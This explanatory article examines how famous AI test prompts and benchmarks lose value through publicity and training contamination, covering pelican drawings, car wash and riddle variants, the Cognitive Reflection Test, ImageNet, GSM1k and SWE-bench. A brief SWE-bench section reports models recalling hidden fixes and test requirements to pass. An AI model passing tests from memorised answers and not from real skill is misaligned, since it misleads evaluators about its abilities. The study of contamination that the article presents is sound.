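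They aren't equally difficult, however. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, a frame that reaches both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge found one of these missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures. "Plane" was hard because the word is ambiguous. Models often drew the animal standing on a flat surface, and Castillo regrets not writing "airplane". So even if a lab had trained its model on pelicans and bicycles, the model might still draw them worse than a cat on a skateboard.

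#### Adjusting for difficulty

Castillo therefore fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to the score. He included a term for each lab to account for general drawing ability, and a term for each of the 48 combinations to account for difficulty. The remaining terms give three estimates for each of the seven labs: whether it does better than the average lab on pelicans, on bicycles, and on the two together beyond what its other pelicans and bicycles predict.

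| Possible boost | Largest estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | +0.14 | 0.25 or higher |
| Any animal on a bicycle | +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 |
| The exact combination | +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 |

Only Gemini's result for bicycles is below 0.05. But when a researcher runs 21 tests at that threshold, about one will pass by luck (21 × 0.05 ≈ 1.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

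1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 66%

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is far above that.

No lab, then, showed a significant boost on the pelican riding a bicycle, but a lab could still have had one that the test missed. Each lab's model drew that exact combination only three times, and Castillo puts the uncertainty in his estimates at about ±0.6 points on average. He says the test would miss any boost smaller than that. It would also miss a boost of exactly 0.6 points about half the time. A boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each score is the average of three ratings, so that is almost like raising all three by a full point.

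GLM-5.2 is the obvious candidate for a follow-up. Castillo looked through the drawings before analysing any scores, and GLM's first pelican was the only one that seemed slightly better than the same model's other drawings. The study cost about $80, or 8 cents a drawing, so a few hundred more from this model would be cheap.

The regression also compares each lab only with the average lab, a limitation that more drawings wouldn't remove. If all seven labs had trained on the famous prompt and gained half a point from it, the term for that combination would absorb the half point, and each lab's own boost would come out as zero. The low raw ranking makes a large shared boost unlikely, unless a pelican on a bicycle is exceptionally hard to draw. A better check would be to pool all the labs and test whether the combination scores higher than pelicans and bicycles do separately. Castillo has published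 the data, so anyone could do this.

The judge may also be unreliable. Castillo didn't test whether Luna gives the same picture the same score twice, and if Luna can't tell good drawings from bad ones, its scores would show no boost even if there was one. Luna also belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged, but this matters less because a bias toward that model's style would raise that model's scores on all 48 prompts.

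#### Do the pelicans look memorised?

Willison had said he would check whether models draw other creatures facing the same way as the pelican, and the study also shows that they usually do. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures faced right, as did 78% of all the pelicans. Antelopes on scooters and pelicans on scooters each faced right in 20 of 21 pictures. If the true rate for pelicans on bicycles were 95%, all 21 would face right about a third of the time.

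Castillo also looked for repeated details, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to list what was in each picture. The models repeated details, but not noticeably more often on the famous prompt than on others. Every picture of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

Willison (2026) called the study an "excellent piece of work" and described his own earlier checks as random spot-checking.

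### Training on a whole family of drawings

Castillo's grid can detect a lab's training on the famous prompt, but not its training on drawing in general. Some invented scores show why. The last column takes the famous prompt's score, subtracts the two middle averages, and adds back the average for everything else. The result is the part of the score that neither pelicans nor bicycles explain.

| What the lab trained on | Pelican on bicycle | Pelican on other vehicles | Other animals on bicycle | Other animals on other vehicles | Unexplained part |
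|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Only the famous prompt | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | +1.0 |
| Pelicans | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Animals on vehicles | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0 |

Training on pelicans would show up when pelicans are compared with other animals, but training on animals riding vehicles raises all the scores by the same amount, so it looks exactly like being good at drawing. Castillo acknowledges this and calls such training "SVGmaxxing".

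A lab that wanted better pelican drawings would probably train on many animals and vehicles. One Hacker News commenter argued that a researcher with that aim would "almost certainly" vary them at random during training, and that fine-tuning on Willison's one sentence would be amateurish. The commenter had no reason to think anyone was doing either.

Google has been open about working on SVG, and it advertised improved SVG animation when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes a video from Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car and a turtle doing a skateboard trick. Willison had said he would test any model that drew an excellent pelican with other creatures on other vehicles, and Google had now published several such combinations itself. Google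 chose these examples, but they are good evidence that the model's skill wasn't limited to pelicans on bicycles.

To detect this broader kind of training, a tester has to find out where the improvement stops. The tester can start with other animals on vehicles, then try icons and diagrams in SVG, pictures in other formats, and finally spatial problems that involve no drawing. If a model improves a lot on animals and hardly at all on icons, somebody probably trained it on animals. One Hacker News commenter asked several chatbots for a simple knife icon for a crime map and got poor results from all of them. Another had the impression that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved greatly in SVG animation without being impressive at much else. Neither tested this systematically.

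A lab that trains its model on SVG in general isn't cheating, since people do want good drawings. But anyone who treats the pelican drawing as a sign of general quality will overrate the model. Testing other animals and vehicles won't reveal the mistake, because the training improves those drawings too.

### Removing the reason for the answer

Testing with variants has a similar limit for the car wash question. Suppose a developer trains a model on hundreds of errands for which the user needs the car, such as buying petrol or replacing tyres. The model could learn to notice when an errand requires a car, or it could learn to answer "drive" to any walk-or-drive question. Either way, it would pass every variant in which the user needs the car.

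To separate them, Li and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the hidden requirement and once without it. They define selectivity as

*S* = *pA* − *pR*

where *pA* is the probability that the model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement is active, and *pR* is the probability that it chooses the same action when the researchers have removed the requirement. For the car wash, *pA* is how often the model says to drive when the user wants the car washed. *pR* is how often it says to drive when the user only wants a gift card from the car wash counter.

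| Imaginary model | "Drive" for the wash (*pA*) | "Drive" for the gift card (*pR*) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "walk" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Usually considers the errand | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A test that includes only the car wash question would give full marks to a model that always answers "drive". That model has a selectivity of zero, as does one that always answers "walk", because neither model's answer depends on the errand.

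One pair isn't enough, however. A model that has memorised the famous question word for word, and otherwise tends to answer "walk", would say "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card. It would score a perfect 1 without understanding either question. Testers therefore need pairs built on questions that aren't famous.

The same approach works for letter counting. The misspelling "strawbery" has only two r's, but a model that has stored the answer "three" will probably still output it. The blogger who accidentally asked ChatGPT about the e's in "strawberry" ran this kind of test.

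Li and colleagues convert selectivity to a percentage-like score by averaging the accuracy on the two versions:

paired accuracy = (*pA* + (1 − *pR*)) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

They then work out how much the ordinary, one-sided accuracy *pA* overstates it:

*pA* − paired accuracy = (*pR* − (1 − *pA*)) / 2

*pR* is the rate at which the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − *pA* is the rate at which it misses one that is there. One-sided testing therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that makes the first mistake more often than the second.

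### Building pairs that differ in one fact

The gift card question comes from the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the researchers' set of 500 prompts, and doesn't match the original very closely. In one version the user wants the car washed before a road trip, and in the other they want a gift card for a friend's birthday. If a model changes its answer, the trip or the birthday might be part of the reason. Li and colleagues audited 100 such pairs from HOB and found that the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. Only four pairs were close enough to meet the standard the researchers later adopted.

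They built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to fix this. One of its pairs differs by a single word, "couch" or "lamp", which changes whether the user can carry the object. Across all 100 pairs, the two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word.

Li and colleagues had people decide which of 141 candidate pairs to keep. Five raters from a pool of 22 judged each version. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and changing the one fact had to reverse their preference. Two more people then checked that nothing else had changed. The researchers set these rules before testing any model.

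The car wash scenario was left out of CORE-100 because it failed validation, even after the one rewrite the rules allowed. That may not be surprising, since only 71.5% of people chose to drive in Opper's survey and the rules required four in five. However, the survey used different wording, and its respondents were in more of a hurry.

Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options.

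| Model | *pA* | *pR* | *S* | Rank on *pA* | Rank on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
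| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | | |

One-sided testing overstated all ten models' scores by 4 to 11 percentage points, and each gap was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fourth because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted on a requirement the researchers had removed.

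The change in Opus's rank is less certain than the flattery. The top five models all score between 0.96 and 1.00 on *pA*, and their uncertainty ranges for *S* overlap. Opus's range is 0.74 to 0.89, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 0.82 to 0.92.

Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a user might not. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash means the car doesn't get washed. A model that errs towards driving could therefore be the better adviser, but its perfect score on the car wash question wouldn't prove that it had taken the car into account.

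When the models still failed to notice a requirement, it was mostly on questions of the car-wash type. They chose the right action 73% of the time on those questions, compared with 92% or more on every other type. When a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the average model said to drive only 46% of the time.

### A prompt that looked like a fix

One-sided testing can also make a fix look better than it is. Li and colleagues told the model to list the conditions "that must be true for the stated goal to be accomplished" before answering. With this instruction, the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%.

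On the pairs in CORE-100, the same instruction did not help GPT-5.4. The model chose the required action about as often as before (up 0.4 percentage points), but it more often applied requirements that weren't there (up 4.9 points). Its selectivity fell by 0.044, though that drop isn't significant after correcting for the number of prompts and models in the study.

Li and colleagues say GPT-5.4 was already near its ceiling on the questions with an active requirement, where it chose correctly 92% of the time overall. But nearly all its misses were on the 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, the problem that made the question famous. It chose correctly only 47% of the time on those, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet listing the conditions barely helped.

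It isn't clear why the two benchmarks give different results for GPT-5.4. On HOB, the instruction seemed to help it both with and without the hidden requirement. HOB uses free-form answers, looser pairs and a model as the grader, while CORE-100 uses a forced choice that a program can read. Any of these differences could be the cause.

The reason is clearer for Llama 4 Scout, whose overall HOB score rose by 6.6 points. All of that gain came from questions where the researchers had removed the requirement. The instruction looked like a fix in the overall score, but on the questions it was supposed to help with, the model's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

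Testing three of the instructions on four models gave twelve comparisons on CORE-100. Selectivity improved significantly in only one of them, by 0.041, when DeepSeek R1 first broke the goal into steps. This makes Jo's results harder to interpret, because Jo tested the STAR template only on the car wash question, where driving is the right answer. The template might have led the model to reason about the errand, or just to recommend the car.

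Models can make the same mistake when they grade answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 answers to mark, along with a note about the requirement that each scenario was testing. On versions of the scenarios without the requirement, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong. When they removed the note, it marked all 96 correctly.

### When a model learns the trick too well

A model over-corrects when it learns the trick in one question and then applies it to questions that have no trick. The clearest example in the CORE-100 study came from telling models to imagine that the most important thing in the question was missing. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent requirements 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its score on the original questions hardly changed, so a test using only those questions would have missed the problem.

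Models show the same effect on classic riddles without such an instruction. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle has three doors, leading to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first door leads to "a room of nothing" and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so the first door is safest.

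Nine models answered each version ten times, and 100 people each answered six questions. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from a clever interpretation that the riddle didn't need.

Fascendini and colleagues also recorded how often answers relied on a trick. We can subtract the rate for altered riddles from the rate for real ones to get a rough measure of selectivity.

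| | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right | Trick used on real | Trick used on altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% | 98% | 3% | 94 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 62% | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% | 93% | 68% | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| People | 51% | 81% | 63% | 12% | 52 points |

Opus scored highest of the nine models on the real riddles and lowest on the altered ones. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, did twice as well as Opus on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro told the two kinds apart better than the people did, which doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that current models lack this flexibility.

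To test whether memory caused the mistakes, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle would have about a 43% chance if its memory of the original were one standard deviation better. We would expect this if models retrieve a stored answer, but the study only observed a correlation and didn't train any models to test whether memory was the cause. Remembering a riddle also doesn't always lead to the mistake. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, but Gemini still noticed when the trick had been removed.

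The wording of the altered riddles might be part of the problem, though the people in the study read the same words and mostly gave the obvious answer. The riddles often keep the ending "How is this possible?", which suggests a puzzle, so a cooperative listener might well suspect a trick. One asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday.

All the models answered with their reasoning modes off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. Reasoning doesn't always prevent errors, though, since DeepSeek R1 was reasoning when it mistook the car wash question for a riddle.

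The problem also predates these models. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles and tested them on models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the standard solution. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but didn't close the gap.

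Fascendini and colleagues suggest training models on questions that look like riddles but aren't. They add that researchers would then need to check whether any improvement carries over to other subjects. A model could learn to give the plain answer to everything that looks like a riddle and start failing real riddles.

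## When a well-known test keeps its value, and what can replace it

Psychologists have a counterpart to the strawberry question. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure how readily people question an answer that comes to mind quickly. The test has since spread through bestselling books, newspapers and psychology courses. Psychologists have studied how this publicity affects it, and the damage seems to be smaller than many of them expected.

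### What publicity did to the bat and the ball

Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim*, gave the CRT to 142 online volunteers and then asked whether they had seen any of the problems before. Just over half had. They averaged 2.36 correct answers out of three, while the others averaged 1.48. Familiarity went with better results on every problem:

| Problem | Correct among people who had seen it | Correct among the rest |
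|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 73.8% | 40.7% |
| Widgets | 87.2% | 53.7% |
| Lily pads | 86.5% | 63.3% |

About a quarter of the people who had seen the bat-and-ball problem before still got it wrong, so Haigh's abstract overstates the result when it says that people who had seen a problem "nearly always" solved it. Many had met the problems in earlier studies and may never have learned the answers. People who thought they had seen at least one answer averaged 2.59, compared with 2.13 for people who had seen only the problems.

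Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a similar but smaller gap among 2,272 people, 44% of whom had done such tasks before. The experienced group was also younger and better educated, so some of the gap may come from who encounters these puzzles.

A test can remain useful even when scores rise. Researchers mostly use the CRT to predict other things, such as how well people avoid common errors in reasoning. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, reanalysed six studies with almost 2,500 participants to check whether it still predicts these things in people who have seen it before. The experienced group got 55% of the answers right and the inexperienced group 34%, but the CRT's correlations with other measures were mostly similar in the two groups. Only three differed significantly, and all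 three were stronger in the experienced group.

The study provides little evidence about people who have simply learned the answer "5 cents", who are the closest equivalent to a model trained on articles about a famous prompt. Participants reported their own experience with the test, and most of those who gave a number had seen it only one to three times. Nobody asked whether they had been told the answers.

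### How scores can rise while the ranking holds

If everyone's score goes up by one point, the ranking stays the same, and so does the test's correlation with anything else. The harder case is when only some people gain. Suppose a fraction *p* of people gain *b* points from having seen the test, and that who gains has nothing to do with ability. If the variance of the scores would otherwise be *V*, the test's correlations are multiplied by

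√(*V* / (*V* + *b*²*p*(1 − *p*)))

In Haigh's data, *b* is 0.88, *p* is about one half, and *V* is about 1.19, which gives 0.93. A correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.37, a difference that a study of a few hundred people could easily miss.

The gains may also go mostly to people who were already good at the test. Bialek and Pennycook suggest that less reflective people don't realise that an apparently easy question must have a catch if researchers keep asking it. These people continue to answer "10 cents", so they still rank below more reflective people. Bialek and Pennycook also suggest that reflective people take part in more studies, in which case experience doesn't cause the higher scores. The difference in education that Stieger and Reips found fits this second explanation, but neither study can show which explanation is correct.

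A ceiling on the scores does more harm. Of the people in Haigh's study who had seen a problem before, 61.6% got all three right, and the CRT can't rank those people against each other. The test still seems useful overall. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) found that it predicted a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments better than typical maths tests did.

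A single test prompt is much more fragile. In the earlier example of a fixed question, learning the answer raised an unskilled model's pass rate from 10% to 95%, a gain larger than the 80-point gap that had separated it from a skilled model.

### Two tests rebuilt for machines

Machine-learning researchers have checked famous tests by building new copies of them. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers (programs that name what a picture shows) on the same test images. After researchers had tuned programs on those images for years, many people suspected that the improvements would not carry over to other photographs.

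Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set by repeating the original process. They collected photographs of a similar period from the same website, Flickr, and hired online workers to filter them under the original instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

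The order of the classifiers barely changed, however. In percentages, the two accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If tuning had inflated the old scores, we would expect the later classifiers to have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them over more rounds, and the slope of new scores against old would be below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder and that tuning was an unlikely cause of the drop.

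Even that drop was partly measurement error. Recht and colleagues had used people's judgments of the images to match the new set to the old one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) collected these judgments again and corrected a statistical bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. If a careful copy with 10,000 images can be off by eight points, a tester who writes one variant of a famous prompt can easily produce one that is simply harder than the original.

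The other case is closer to today's chatbots. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), human writers produced a matching set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. People solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes (4.36 and 4.07 on average). Asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they did little better than chance.

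Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them fairly consistently. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

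Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have learned arithmetic well enough that having seen the questions made no difference. The researchers lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

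Both studies are now dated. The classifiers are from the 2010s or earlier, and the arithmetic results are from the spring and summer of 2024, when the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a more recent test, did not keep its value. It has 500 programming problems, each from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this selection of problems in August 2024, and AI companies regularly quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

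OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the hidden tests often reject correct work. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

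That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and a score above that limit would have been a sign that a model knew the hidden requirements.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the problem didn't specify.

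The examples show that the models had trained on some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores. The faulty tests were there from the start, so publicity didn't cause them. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Three conditions for survival

These cases can be compared by treating a model's score as its ability plus a boost from earlier exposure to the test. For any two models,

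difference in scores = difference in ability + difference in boosts

A famous test misleads people when exposure to it has raised some models' scores more than others'. It can keep its value if the models have had equal exposure, if the task is too rich to memorise, or if the easiest way to pass is to acquire the ability it tests.

#### Equal exposure

If two models gain equally from exposure to a test, it can still show which is better. This may be why ImageNet's rankings held up. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt argues that the rankings of the ImageNet era were reliable, while the accuracy figures didn't carry over even to similar data. With language models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect, a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test".

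Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even this out. For each of 24 benchmarks, they gave 61 open models the same practice material before testing them. The average agreement between rankings from different benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from about 76%.

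Equal practice can also remove an apparent improvement. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. Those versions scored 27 points higher on average in published results. Wang and Heckel gave every model practice with one solved example, then trained it on the test questions, treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. Most of the gap disappeared, though models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

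These experiments used fairly small models whose parameters anyone can download. Ordinary users can't retrain ChatGPT before they test it, or check its exposure to the test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Practice also wouldn't make the strawberry question useful again, because every model could learn to say "three" and there would be no differences left to rank.

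Models are most nearly equal in their exposure to a question when it is new. Opper tested 53 models on the car wash question four days after it first spread, when few of them could have trained on it. A model trained in the autumn of 2026 may have had months of articles about the question to learn from, while an older one had none. People still compare new models with older ones on this question, which is unfair to the older ones.

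#### A task too rich to memorise

The boost stays small if there is no single answer for a model to memorize, as with the pelican drawing. Castillo found no clear sign of a special boost for the famous combination, though his study could have missed a modest one.

Even a long or difficult test can lose its value if its answers are public. The problems in SWE-bench Verified take skill to solve, but each came with a published fix, sometimes only a few lines long, that a model could memorise.

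#### When learning the skill is the cheapest way to pass

The boost does no harm if it comes from a real gain in the ability. Suppose a model needs *c* training examples to memorise one answer and *C* examples to learn the skill. Memorising a test with *n* questions then takes *nc* examples, so learning the skill is cheaper when

*n* > *C* / *c*

If *c* is 20 and *C* is 2,000 (both invented), a test needs more than 100 questions before learning the skill takes less effort than learning the answers. For a single question, the skill would have to be about as easy to learn as the answer, which could be nearly true of letter counting but is very unlikely for the car wash question. GSM8k has thousands of questions, which may help explain why the strongest models had also learned to solve new ones.

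This condition protects only the ability that the test measures directly, not the test's value as a guide to general quality.

### Keeping a prompt secret

The most direct replacement for a famous prompt is one that nobody else knows, like Willison's secret variants, though he uses up a variant each time he publishes its result.

Zhang and colleagues kept their arithmetic problems private too, but promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Others could then check the work. The problems were never completely secret, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought companies didn't usually train on such requests, but held back some extra problems in case the main set leaked.

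If a tester keeps a prompt private, readers have to trust the tester about the wording, the number of attempts and the decision to publish. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt in advance, a short code computed from its text, to prove later that the wording didn't change. But the hash doesn't show that the tester ran the prompt fairly or reported every result.

A secret prompt also can't serve as a common reference, which is much of what makes a famous one useful. If 100 people each tested a different model with their own secret prompt, they couldn't directly compare any two of the models.

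Private tests for harder work also take a lot of resources, as OpenAI acknowledges in recommending them. Its example is GDPval, a set of tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade.

### Generating new questions and renewing old ones

A tester can publish a program that generates new questions instead of keeping one question secret. For letter counting, a short program can pick a word and a letter at random, compute the answer and never use that pair again. Anyone can run the program, so this approach keeps more of the openness of a famous prompt than secrecy does.

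Models can also be tuned to the method used to generate new questions. Zhang and colleagues note that programs that generate maths problems by changing the numbers cover only a tiny part of what a person could ask. A model may learn the template and remain weak on everything outside it. Generating new tests is also harder for errands and drawings, because people have to check that each new errand has a clear right answer and judge each new drawing.

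Results from the CRT are mixed on whether rewording is enough. Haigh cites a study by Chandler and colleagues in which people who had taken part in more online studies did much better on the original problems (a correlation of 0.79), but not on a reworded version (0.04). *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019; three studies, 3,660 participants in total) found that time spent on a panel of paid participants also affected answers to problems that were only similar to the bat and ball. People may learn to expect a trick even when they can't recall the answer.

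Some psychologists now combine several precautions. *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning* used six newer trick questions and mixed in four ordinary ones so that participants wouldn't expect a trick every time. It also asked participants whether they had seen each question before, and left out answers to the familiar ones. Ordinary questions would be just as useful for catching AI models that find tricks where there are none. Asking a model whether it has seen a question is less reliable than asking a person, so a tester would do better to compare the question's publication date with the model's training cutoff.

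Another option is to replace all the questions at regular intervals. This makes scores harder to compare over time, because a lower score on this year's questions could mean a worse model or harder questions. ImageNet shows how much harder new questions can lower scores, even when researchers try hard to keep the difficulty the same. A tester can estimate the change in difficulty by giving the same models both the old and new questions for a while, but this takes more work, and good questions are slow to produce. GSM1k started with 2,108 problems, of which only 1,205 made the final set.

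### Making the prompt harder

Willison made his prompt harder in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro drew what he called "genuinely an excellent pelican". He wrote that his benchmark was starting to feel "a little bit too basic". The new version specifies a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage and lists the features he looks for.

This gives good models more room to differ, and viewers can check the result against a list instead of relying on a general impression. Willison tried the new prompt on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of their results seemed to reflect that the California brown pelican isn't actually brown.

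However, older models have no drawings for the new prompt unless somebody runs it on them. The new prompt is also longer and tests slightly different things. It states that the bicycle needs spokes and that the cyclist has to pedal, which the original leaves the model to work out, and it adds a question about birds. It is as public as the original, so developers can train for it just as easily.

A harder version of a test may not stay useful for long. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

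An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%. Even by the lower figure, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

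### Limiting how often a question appears

Computerised exams have a further method, which is to limit how many candidates see each question. An adaptive exam picks questions to suit the candidate's level, so without a limit it would use the most informative ones constantly. Under a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the computer first selects a question and then runs a lottery to decide whether to show it:

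*P*(shown) = *P*(selected) × *P*(shown | selected)

If the computer would select a question for 80% of candidates but at most 20% may see it, the computer shows the question only one in four times it is selected and otherwise moves on to another.

A group of AI testers could do something similar with a pool of 1,000 prompts, from which each tester draws ten at random. Each prompt would reach only 1% of the testers. But two testers would share a prompt only about one time in ten, so to compare their results they would need to know how difficult each prompt is. Somebody would also have to maintain the pool and decide who may draw from it.

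The method works less well for AI because a person usually takes an exam once or twice, while an AI company receives the questions every time anyone tests its models. After 100 testers had each sent their ten prompts to the same company, it would have received about 63% of the pool (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 testers, more than 99%.
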